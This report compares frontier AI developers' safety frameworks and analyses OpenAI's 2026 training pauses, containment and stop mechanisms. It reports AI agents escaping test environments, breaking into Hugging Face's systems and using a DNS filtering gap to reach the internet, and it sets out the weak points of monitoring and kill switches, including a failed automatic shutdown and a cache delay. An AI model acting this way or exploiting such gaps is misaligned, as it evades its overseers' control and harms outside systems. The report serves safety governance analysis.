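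- "Substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main test. Meta's glossary explains the first as being "a material factor" in an outcome and the second as being "an essential controlling factor", which is a much higher bar.
- A break-in now counts if the victim has typical defences. In 2025 the victim had to have a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection.
- Meta added loss of control to its list of dangers, meaning that people could no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. The 2025 version covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.
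- The framework covers more models. It now applies to any model that Meta develops for deployment with at least 10²⁶ training operations, or that is likely to surpass Meta's existing models in a dangerous area. In 2025 a model had to match or exceed the most advanced models in existence.

Version 2 thus covers more models and covers them earlier, but requires less of Meta when a model reaches the top tier. A developer could defend this tradeoff by arguing that a rule that almost never applies does little good, and that a company may be more willing to rate a model Critical if the rating doesn't automatically stop the project. Meta doesn't make this argument. It promises in version 2 to justify the changes in each update, but its change log records the move from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" without giving a reason.

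The table and text of version 2 differ on whether Meta still has any duty to stop development. In the table, Meta allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define those levels. In the text below, it says it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and its validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it would have to stop developing a Critical model that lacked such safeguards. Meta also says that the security these models need is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need wider access to a model than the security would allow. This statement is hard to reconcile with the tier's label, "Develop with Mitigations", and may be left over from the earlier rule.

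A literal halt to development would also prevent Meta from testing the safeguards that would allow work to resume, because Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release. A workable rule must therefore exempt safety testing, but Meta has not written such an exemption. On the fairest reading, Meta still has a duty to stop under some conditions, but the duty is in the explanatory text and nothing triggers it automatically.

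### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

In the first version of its framework, dated 18 December, OpenAI (2023) rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. The ratings after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release a model or develop it further, and the limit was stricter for release.

If safeguards lowered a model's rating from critical to medium, OpenAI could develop and release it. If they lowered it only to high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not release it. If the rating stayed at critical, OpenAI had to hold off on both. Like Meta's 2025 rules, this was a conditional halt, because the company could continue with a very dangerous model as long as it believed its safeguards worked.

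OpenAI dropped these ratings in version 2, of 15 April 2025. It removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. High and Critical now describe only what a model can do, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. A model that reaches High needs suitable security while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

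The change makes the tiers clearer, because adding a filter no longer alters a model's rating, but it makes the standard for release less clear. Under the old rule, as Fortune (2025) summarised it, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new one, OpenAI has to decide that the remaining risk is small enough, without a named level to measure it against. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need about its safeguards against misuse. Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

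The duties at the High tier vary by area:

- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders.
- In cybersecurity, it must have both of these, and must also guard against the model acting on its own before its staff use the model on a large scale. OpenAI's concern is that a model good at hacking could get past the company's own monitoring and containment, on which its control of every other risk depends.
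- In AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is High-standard security.

In November 2026, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level, and both models were rated High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. Astra's self-improvement rating adds no specific requirements, because a High rating in biology already requires the same standard of security. OpenAI meant the High self-improvement level to be a milestone by which it should have made "significant progress" on large investments in safety research, operations and security, but it didn't make that progress a condition for releasing the model.

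In all three areas, the Critical tier requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, this clause lets development resume once OpenAI has written down the measures a Critical model would need, even if it has not yet put them in place. The duty to put them in place comes from the general rule that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development.

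OpenAI therefore stops if it hasn't finished writing its own standard, whereas Meta in 2025 would have stopped if it couldn't make a model safe. OpenAI would never have to halt under this clause if it wrote a good standard in advance, which gives it a sensible reason to prepare early. But OpenAI sets the standard itself, and version 2 contains no minimum for it to meet. Version 2 also doesn't specify whether "further development" refers to the Critical model, its successors or everything the company is building.

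OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it hadn't done so when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. When it announced that rating, OpenAI did describe the safeguards it thought a model with Astra's hacking ability needed against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. When OpenAI released Astra two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

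The September announcement could count as the specification that version 2 demands, although OpenAI never added it to the framework. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI had known since 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, but it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. If the duty to halt began with that doubt, some development continued before OpenAI had published a Critical standard. The duty may instead have begun with the firm rating, which came on the same day as the standard. Version 2 supports this second reading slightly better, because its halt clause applies to models that meet the Critical definition, while models only "forecasted" to reach it need additional safeguards.

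### The revision that OpenAI promised

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and deployment. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It published early guidelines in the meantime, and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, still sorts models into High and Critical in the three areas of version 2.

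OpenAI now does more in practice than its written rules require. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Version 2 has no such general review between research and use by employees. A company can loosen its practice as quickly as tighten it, and outsiders have no change log in which to track the changes.

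In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework is separate from the promised revision, and in it OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The tiers and the halt clause of April 2025 therefore still apply.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

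Google DeepMind has no tier at which development stops. It sets precautions separately for each dangerous ability, so a model that reaches the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks requires different measures from one that could replace Google's AI researchers. Greater danger requires stronger security and a more demanding safety case, but it doesn't move the model into a different category. Because each level already marks the minimum ability needed for severe harm, the company asks at every level whether the available mitigations are good enough.

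Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it publicly releases a model that reaches one of its capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In version 3 of its framework, published in September 2025, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research. Under the February 2025 version, if the available mitigations might not be sufficient, the company's response "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. METR counted this as a condition for halting, although the word "may" commits the company to very little.

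Anthropic once had the firmest rule, a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, largely because it no longer thought one company should stop alone while others continued. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The four capability thresholds, and the strong safety argument for each, are part of the recommendations.

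Anthropic's own commitments are mostly about planning and disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and in some circumstances has outsiders review those reports. Version 3 still includes a limited promise to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Whether a model triggers a delay therefore depends partly on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

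### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and a Chinese framework

The frameworks of these other developers are shorter, and the rules below come from the versions of 2025.

Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework has four levels of risk, from low to critical. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its mitigation methods catch up. This is one of the industry's clearest commitments to halt, and it isn't limited to models in the critical tier. As in Meta's 2025 rules, the failure of safeguards triggers it.

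Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also published in February 2025, has a single "Critical Capability Threshold" for each danger. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon, which is close to OpenAI's High tier despite the word "critical". Amazon promises not to deploy a model over the threshold without "appropriate safeguards", but makes no similar promise about developing one.

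xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025, relies on test scores instead of tiers. One criterion for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. xAI also said it would "temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. That is an emergency brake on a running system, and it doesn't commit the company to stop training the next one.

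NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment matches the strength of its precautions to a risk score. NVIDIA would at first give only essential staff access to a frontier model's weights. If people misused the model, NVIDIA could later withdraw it or return to an earlier version. These measures restrict who can use a model but don't commit NVIDIA to stop building it.

In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has three zones, green, yellow and red. Developers can deploy green-zone models routinely, while yellow-zone models need stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. The red zone requires "suspension of development and/or deployment". This is as strong as Meta's 2025 requirement, except that "and/or" would let a developer suspend deployment but continue training.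 The two organisations wrote the framework as a template for developers in general, so it doesn't bind China's AI companies.

### The same words for different duties

The table compares the developers' rules. "Conditional" means that the developer would or might stop only if some condition besides the model's ability is also met.

| Developer | Version and date | Duty at the high tier | Duty at the severe tier | Stopping development |
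|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.1, 3 February 2025 (replaced) | Do not release until the risk is moderate; core research team only | Stop development; small number of experts only | Promised, until Meta finds adequate mitigations |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | The same before deployment; develop only if risks are "within acceptable levels" | Conditional on the state of the safeguards |
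| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Security during development; sufficient safeguards before deployment | Sufficient safeguards during development as well | Conditional: halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Security and a safety case suited to each Critical Capability Level | No separate tier | Conditional: a hold is one possible response |
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Recommends a strong argument for safety at each threshold | No separate tier | Conditional on Anthropic's lead and on significant risk |
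| Microsoft | February 2025 | Mitigate the risk before deployment | The same, with stronger security | Conditional: pause if it can't mitigate the risk |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Safeguards before deployment | No separate tier | Absent |
| xAI | August 2025 | No tiers; limits on test scores before deployment | No tiers | Absent; may shut down a running system |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | Precautions matched to a risk score | No separate tier | Absent |
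| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Suspend development, deployment or both | Recommended to developers |

The frameworks are most alike in what they require before release. Nearly every company says it will not release a dangerous model until it has added safeguards, and the larger ones also promise to protect the weights. No company treats a dangerous ability as a permanent bar to release. Any of the company frameworks in the table, including Meta's from 2025, would have allowed a company to release a model like Astra if it judged its own safeguards good enough. OpenAI's release of a Critical model therefore departed less from industry rules than one might expect from the label.

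Developers use the word "critical" to mean different things. For OpenAI, "Critical" describes an ability that creates a new kind of danger. For Meta, it can also mean that safeguards have failed. For Google DeepMind and Amazon, it only marks the point where special precautions begin. A headline that a model has crossed a "critical" threshold could therefore mean that its developer must finish a safety case or restrict its own research.

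"Deployment" is just as ambiguous. Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment, but notes that some requirements don't apply to every kind of deployment. Its rule for High models in biology and chemistry refers only to deploying them "externally". OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only before external deployment, and it adds a rule for large-scale internal use only for cybersecurity. If "deployment" means only external use, a company could keep a promise not to deploy a model while its own staff used it widely.

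The developers' commitments to stop differ most in the conditions that trigger them. Microsoft's framework and Meta's 2025 framework base the commitment on whether safeguards work, OpenAI's on whether the company has written a standard, and Anthropic's partly on whether the company is ahead of its rivals. Only the first condition concerns how dangerous the model would be in use. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence comes from the company's own tests of its safeguards.

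## Halting or slowing development

A promise to halt can mean stopping every job that uses a model, or only delaying one training run by a few weeks. In 2026 OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times and for different reasons, and news reports often described these as a single pause.

### What a pause can mean

In the most complete halt, a developer stops all work on a model, including training, testing and internal use, but still needs to protect the weights. Work on other models continues. Meta's 2025 rule for Critical models came close to requiring such a halt, which would have lasted until Meta found adequate mitigations. A developer can also abandon a model permanently and train a replacement.

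A developer can instead hold back a single training run, usually the largest, because it is likely to bring the biggest jump in ability. Smaller runs, tests and released products continue. The hold ends when the developer decides, often using evidence from the smaller runs, that the safeguards around the large run are good enough.

A narrower method is to set a security standard and suspend only the tasks that fall short of it. A task might be one experiment, one round of tests or one group of agents. Tasks that meet the standard continue, and these may include training runs, so the model can keep improving. Each suspended task restarts once engineers have moved it to a suitable environment, so the halt has no single end date.

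Slowing scaling means taking smaller steps in computing power, or waiting longer between them. The developer doesn't have to stop any work and can speed up again whenever it chooses. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has slowed down because they don't know its original schedule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the leading companies had all settled on the "more anodyne" word "pacing". OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as slowing some releases, and OpenAI was also pausing some work, but Axios observed that neither company was stopping development.

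Delaying a release keeps a model from customers but does not necessarily interrupt training or use by staff. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported such a delay on 28 September. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the first Astra model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The new model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company therefore applied a standard of conduct rather than a capability tier.

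### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Most of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model carries out tasks, often by running code and using tools, so it can do damage outside the company before training has finished. A model that is only learning to predict text takes no such actions. OpenAI also paused some inference (running a model to produce output).

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | Trigger |
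|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | Inference for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Other research | Incident |
| Two weeks, probably starting in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some other frontier training | Incident |
| From 7 August | Astra tasks that missed the new security standard | Astra tasks that met it | Possible Critical rating |
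| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Both; OpenAI did not separate them |
| 20 September to 1 October | One training run at first, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers | Incident |

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Common Dreams, a US news site, pointed out that the models had been told to score as well as possible on the test, which makes the popular description of them as "going rogue" somewhat misleading. The agents were pursuing their assigned goal, but by means that nobody had authorised.

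OpenAI later explained that it first stopped inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited and more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", then went through the affected jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to date, because OpenAI published neither a start date nor an end date. On 18 August it described the two weeks in the past tense but said its largest run was still on hold. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the company's first halt in July, after the attack was disclosed.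 In its September account, OpenAI also linked the pause to the incident and said the pause covered "certain" frontier training, including some of Astra's. The incident therefore triggered the pause, even though Astra was not involved.

The suspension of 7 August did result from the tier. OpenAI announced it together with its doubts about Astra. Eleven days later, "a significant number" of the model's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, though jobs that met the standard went ahead.

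OpenAI didn't attribute its hold on the largest run to any single cause. On 18 August it cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It later said that it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for their training environment. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It is unclear whether the large run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it.

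The September halt began with another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model was working on a search task in an environment that should have been offline, with web requests going to a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The model used the gap to contact a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

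OpenAI stopped that run. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon reports that the company decided on 25 September to halt development, hours after disclosing other incidents involving government websites. The affected run therefore stopped on the 20th, while the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

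OpenAI's halt was the broadest of the year, and the company announced it because its containment had failed. It had released Astra, its first Critical model, 17 days before the escape without a comparable halt. Anthropic also acted in response to incidents, after finding three cases in which its models escaped from test environments. In August, it had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By late September, it had frozen the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

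### Whether the Critical rating halted development

Several accounts give the tier a larger role than this. Forkast, a news site, described the hold on the largest run as an operational decision "triggered by an internal risk threshold". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached Critical. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it would slow or stop systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework".

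The dates don't support the claim that the Critical rating halted development. The two-week pause almost certainly began before OpenAI had its doubts about Astra. Those doubts did lead to a suspension, but Astra's compliant training and testing continued. OpenAI restricted its work more while the rating was uncertain than after confirming it. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the rating on 1 September without announcing a new halt, and released Astra on 3 September.

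The possible Critical rating suspended some of the work on Astra and may have prolonged the hold on one large run. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the August pause "narrower than the word implies", and the rating's own effect was narrower still. This does not mean that OpenAI broke its framework, which allows development of a Critical model to continue if the safeguards are sufficient.

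After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The extension is one of the few changes that OpenAI attributed to the Critical tier alone.

It is uncertain how much else would have happened without the tier. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safe scaling, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both accounts can be true. The company learned of the break-in and of Astra's abilities within a few weeks of each other, so an outsider can't attribute every new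 control to one or the other.

### What it takes to stop a model

Different teams at a large AI company may run many jobs on the same model at the same time. To suspend the jobs that miss a standard, the company needs an inventory of running jobs, the model each one uses and what each can access. Checking the jobs can be slow. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to stop a whole class of jobs first, then review them one by one to establish which were safe.

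Someone also needs the authority to stop a job without a long argument. OpenAI's August 2026 rule made stopping the default in the most serious cases. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore don't have to prove that something has gone wrong before they act. This matters because the evidence may be ambiguous and the researchers will usually want their run to continue.

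In the September escape, these arrangements detected the problem but did not stop the run promptly. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule required staff to stop the run about two hours earlier.

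OpenAI described a more general stop mechanism in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site, explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or moves to pause the job directly.
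2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check each time. A job can presumably continue briefly after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually remove it.

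Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns, so a model can't free itself by disabling the switch. But a fault in Control Room can also interrupt research that nobody meant to stop. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on separate, more centralised systems that have their own means of withdrawing a model.

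The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If Control Room had been working on 20 September, and someone had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the whole process would still have taken up to about 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem. A faster switch does little about slow detection or hesitation, and it can't reverse what a model has already done.

Cutting off requests for model output also works better against some kinds of training than others. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of the model's output, so without it a training job soon has nothing to learn from. Training on stored text doesn't request output in this way, so it might continue. This limitation matters less for the dangers of 2026, which came from models that could act.

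### Conditions for restarting

How strict a halt is depends on the conditions for ending it. OpenAI's most precise conditions concerned computer security.

OpenAI judged each Astra task suspended on 7 August by whether it met the new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption and other protection for the weights, and monitoring. On 18 August, OpenAI added a design rule for keeping high-risk jobs off the internet, under which a single compromised job or supporting service should not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. An engineer could check a job against that rule, but OpenAI didn't publish the full standard, so outsiders couldn't tell how demanding it was or how many jobs eventually passed.

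OpenAI used the two-week pause to harden its research environments, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring. It didn't say what level of protection it needed to reach before resuming, or whether it would have extended the pause if the work had taken longer.

The condition for the largest run sounded more demanding. OpenAI would first use smaller runs and tests to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as people intend). It didn't specify what results would be enough. Ten days later it restarted the run, explaining only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The announcement included test results for Astra but none from the smaller runs. OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release but made no equivalent statement about the restarted run, which was for a future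 and presumably more capable version.

OpenAI said that before ending the September halt, it had to validate that it had closed the gap in its network filter and do additional red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first condition is specific, and OpenAI's repair blocked the route at two independent layers. The second could take a day or a month, and OpenAI didn't say what would happen if the testers found another way out. OpenAI also said more broadly that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

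OpenAI treated the model that escaped more strictly, abandoning its training run and planning a new one with more work on alignment, although the old run already penalised this kind of escape. This was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to ending all work on a model, and it acted because of the model's behaviour rather than its capability tier.

OpenAI has since changed the environment that failed. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI resumed frontier training with offline environments and had its strongest models attack the containment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. This is a clearer trigger for future pauses than "confidence", at least for one kind of failure.

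### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It didn't give the cost or the length of the delays. Safety research was also delayed, because testing a model's alignment requires running the model. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

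The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which it estimated uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored jobs use to run a model. The percentage varies a great deal between jobs and does not apply to all the computing power OpenAI owns. Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause has ended.

The commercial cost of delaying Astra was probably small. OpenAI released the model 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical, and some of that time would have gone on testing anyway. The delay had evidently not driven customers away. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of Astra had strained the company's computing capacity. OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to serve existing ones.

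A longer halt would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitment, because it could leave expensive computers idle or let a competitor release a better model first. The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI would accept weeks of disruption, but they provide little evidence about what it would do if the safeguards took a year.

### Whether the delay was long enough

Arguably, the Critical tier worked because OpenAI acted early, restricting work on Astra without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. The definition was written before anyone knew which model would meet it, so OpenAI didn't have to decide from scratch whether Astra's abilities were alarming. The company then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. On this view, a severe tier succeeds if it makes a developer spend time on safeguards that it would otherwise have spent making the model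 more capable.

OpenAI's tests give this view some support. OpenAI built a trap based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests Astra was less likely to repeat the Hugging Face incident. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pause, because OpenAI attributed Astra's alignment to several long-running lines of research.

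The argument for letting work continue is that a halt should last only until adequate safeguards exist. Once a job met the new standard, stopping it would have added little protection and delayed tests that OpenAI needed. OpenAI also found in retrospective tests that the safeguards it already used for public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, part of the solution was to add those safeguards to the research environment, which might have taken only a few weeks.

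Outside reactions to the August announcement were divided. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but warned that details and follow-through would matter, according to the technology news site tbreak. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called it "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

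The September escape counts against the view that OpenAI had found its safeguards quickly enough. It came 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. OpenAI had spent much of August isolating its research jobs from the internet, and its safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't get online. The model got online anyway, and the automatic shutdown meant to limit the damage also failed. OpenAI hasn't said that this was the run it restarted in August, and the consequences were much milder than those at Hugging Face. Still, the weakness was in the kind of protection the earlier delay was supposed to provide.

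A longer pause in August might not have exposed the gap either, since a developer can wait for months without testing the right thing. OpenAI resumed without rigorously testing its containment or proving that its automatic shutdown worked. It began requiring further test attacks on the system before a restart only after the September escape. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

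## Limiting who can use the model

A developer that resumes work on a dangerous model still has to decide who may use it. The developer can give access to one group at a time, starting with a handful of experts and ending with the public, and strengthen its safeguards before each step. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026 with models that were unusually good at hacking.

### From a few experts to the public

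With each step outward, the developer knows less about the people who are using the model.

| Who has access | What they can usually do | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A few named experts | Study the model and test its safeguards, often with refusals switched off | One of them could steal or misuse the model, and so small a group may overlook a problem |
| The core research team | Train, modify and test the model | Attackers have more people and accounts to target, and training jobs can do harm themselves |
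| All staff | Use the model for coding, research and office work | The model may take unauthorised actions on the company's own systems |
| Vetted outside testers | Look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Their findings could leak, and they see only what the developer shows them |
| Verified professional users | Do sensitive work with fewer refusals, such as attacking their own systems to find weaknesses | Someone could lie about their purpose or steal an approved account |
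| The public | Do ordinary work under the full safeguards | Anyone can try to get around the safeguards, and many people will |

More people can use the model at each step, but what they can do with it doesn't always shrink in proportion. For example, a developer may give a verified security company help with attacks that most of the developer's own staff can't get.

A small group of users isn't necessarily a trusted one, either. Under version 2 of its framework, Meta can try a model on a limited percentage of its users, whom it hasn't vetted, before a general release, for instance to compare two versions of a product. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta must run preliminary tests first.

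Outside testers are easier to vet, but they need deep access to be useful, so a leak could do more damage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings.

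### Weights and capabilities

A developer can control who copies, retrains or runs a model by limiting access to its weights. It can also limit which of the model's abilities each user can use, but only while the developer or a cloud company it trusts keeps the weights on its own servers. The public and approved professionals then use the same weights, with different refusals and filters.

This arrangement lets a developer release a model widely while withholding its most dangerous uses. For example, Astra can prepare a customer's tax return but refuse a request for an attack on a browser. Astra also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from ordinary accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk.

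Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from the pathogen trial, keeps its safeguards on for the public but switches them off for approved vaccine laboratories. In the trial, the protected version raised the success rate by 2 percentage points and the unprotected version by 28. If 100 members of the public tried to misuse the protected version, about 2 more would succeed than without it (100 × 0.02). If criminals took over 10 laboratory accounts, about 2.8 more would succeed (10 × 0.28). A few badly vetted professionals can therefore add as much risk as many more malicious members of the public.

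Capability limits work best when dangerous requests look different from harmless ones. In cybersecurity, the two often look the same because defenders and attackers both start by asking the model to find a flaw. Meta acknowledges "the difficulty of cleanly separating offensive and defensive behavior". A developer therefore has to block some legitimate work or allow some dangerous work.

With Astra, OpenAI chose to block more. It warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks and even work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the suspicious action and continue. When a developer uses Astra through the API, which lets other software call the model, the task stops.

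### When limiting access amounts to a halt

Meta's framework states that the security needed at the Critical tier, in particular "strictly scoping down access to model weights", is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

If Meta is right, a strict access limit at this tier would in effect halt development, because too few people could reach the model to continue training it. Meta's 2025 rule limited access to a small number of experts, which would have stopped most of the work even without the accompanying instruction to stop development. The 2026 version requires only "heightened access controls" as far as they are commercially practicable. Meta may not consider a limit practicable if it ends an expensive project, so it could loosen the limit and continue.

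The remark is too sweeping, though, because a researcher can write a training task, start it and read the results without being able to copy the weights. Some people need closer access, such as the engineers who maintain the training system and researchers who study the model's internal workings. Anyone who can run their own code next to the weights might find a way to take them. But a company could let two hundred people submit approved tasks and only five handle the weights. That would slow development without ending it, whereas limiting all access to those five people probably would end it.

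OpenAI kept developing Astra after 7 August under controls that mainly limited what a task could access. It announced no cap on how many staff could use the model.

OpenAI hasn't published how many people could still access Astra's weights, so its experience doesn't show whether development could continue under the very strict limits Meta had in mind. An access limit at the severe tier effectively halts development if it leaves only a handful of people able to work with the model, but it need not if it mainly restricts what each person can do.

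### Astra's restricted cyber functions

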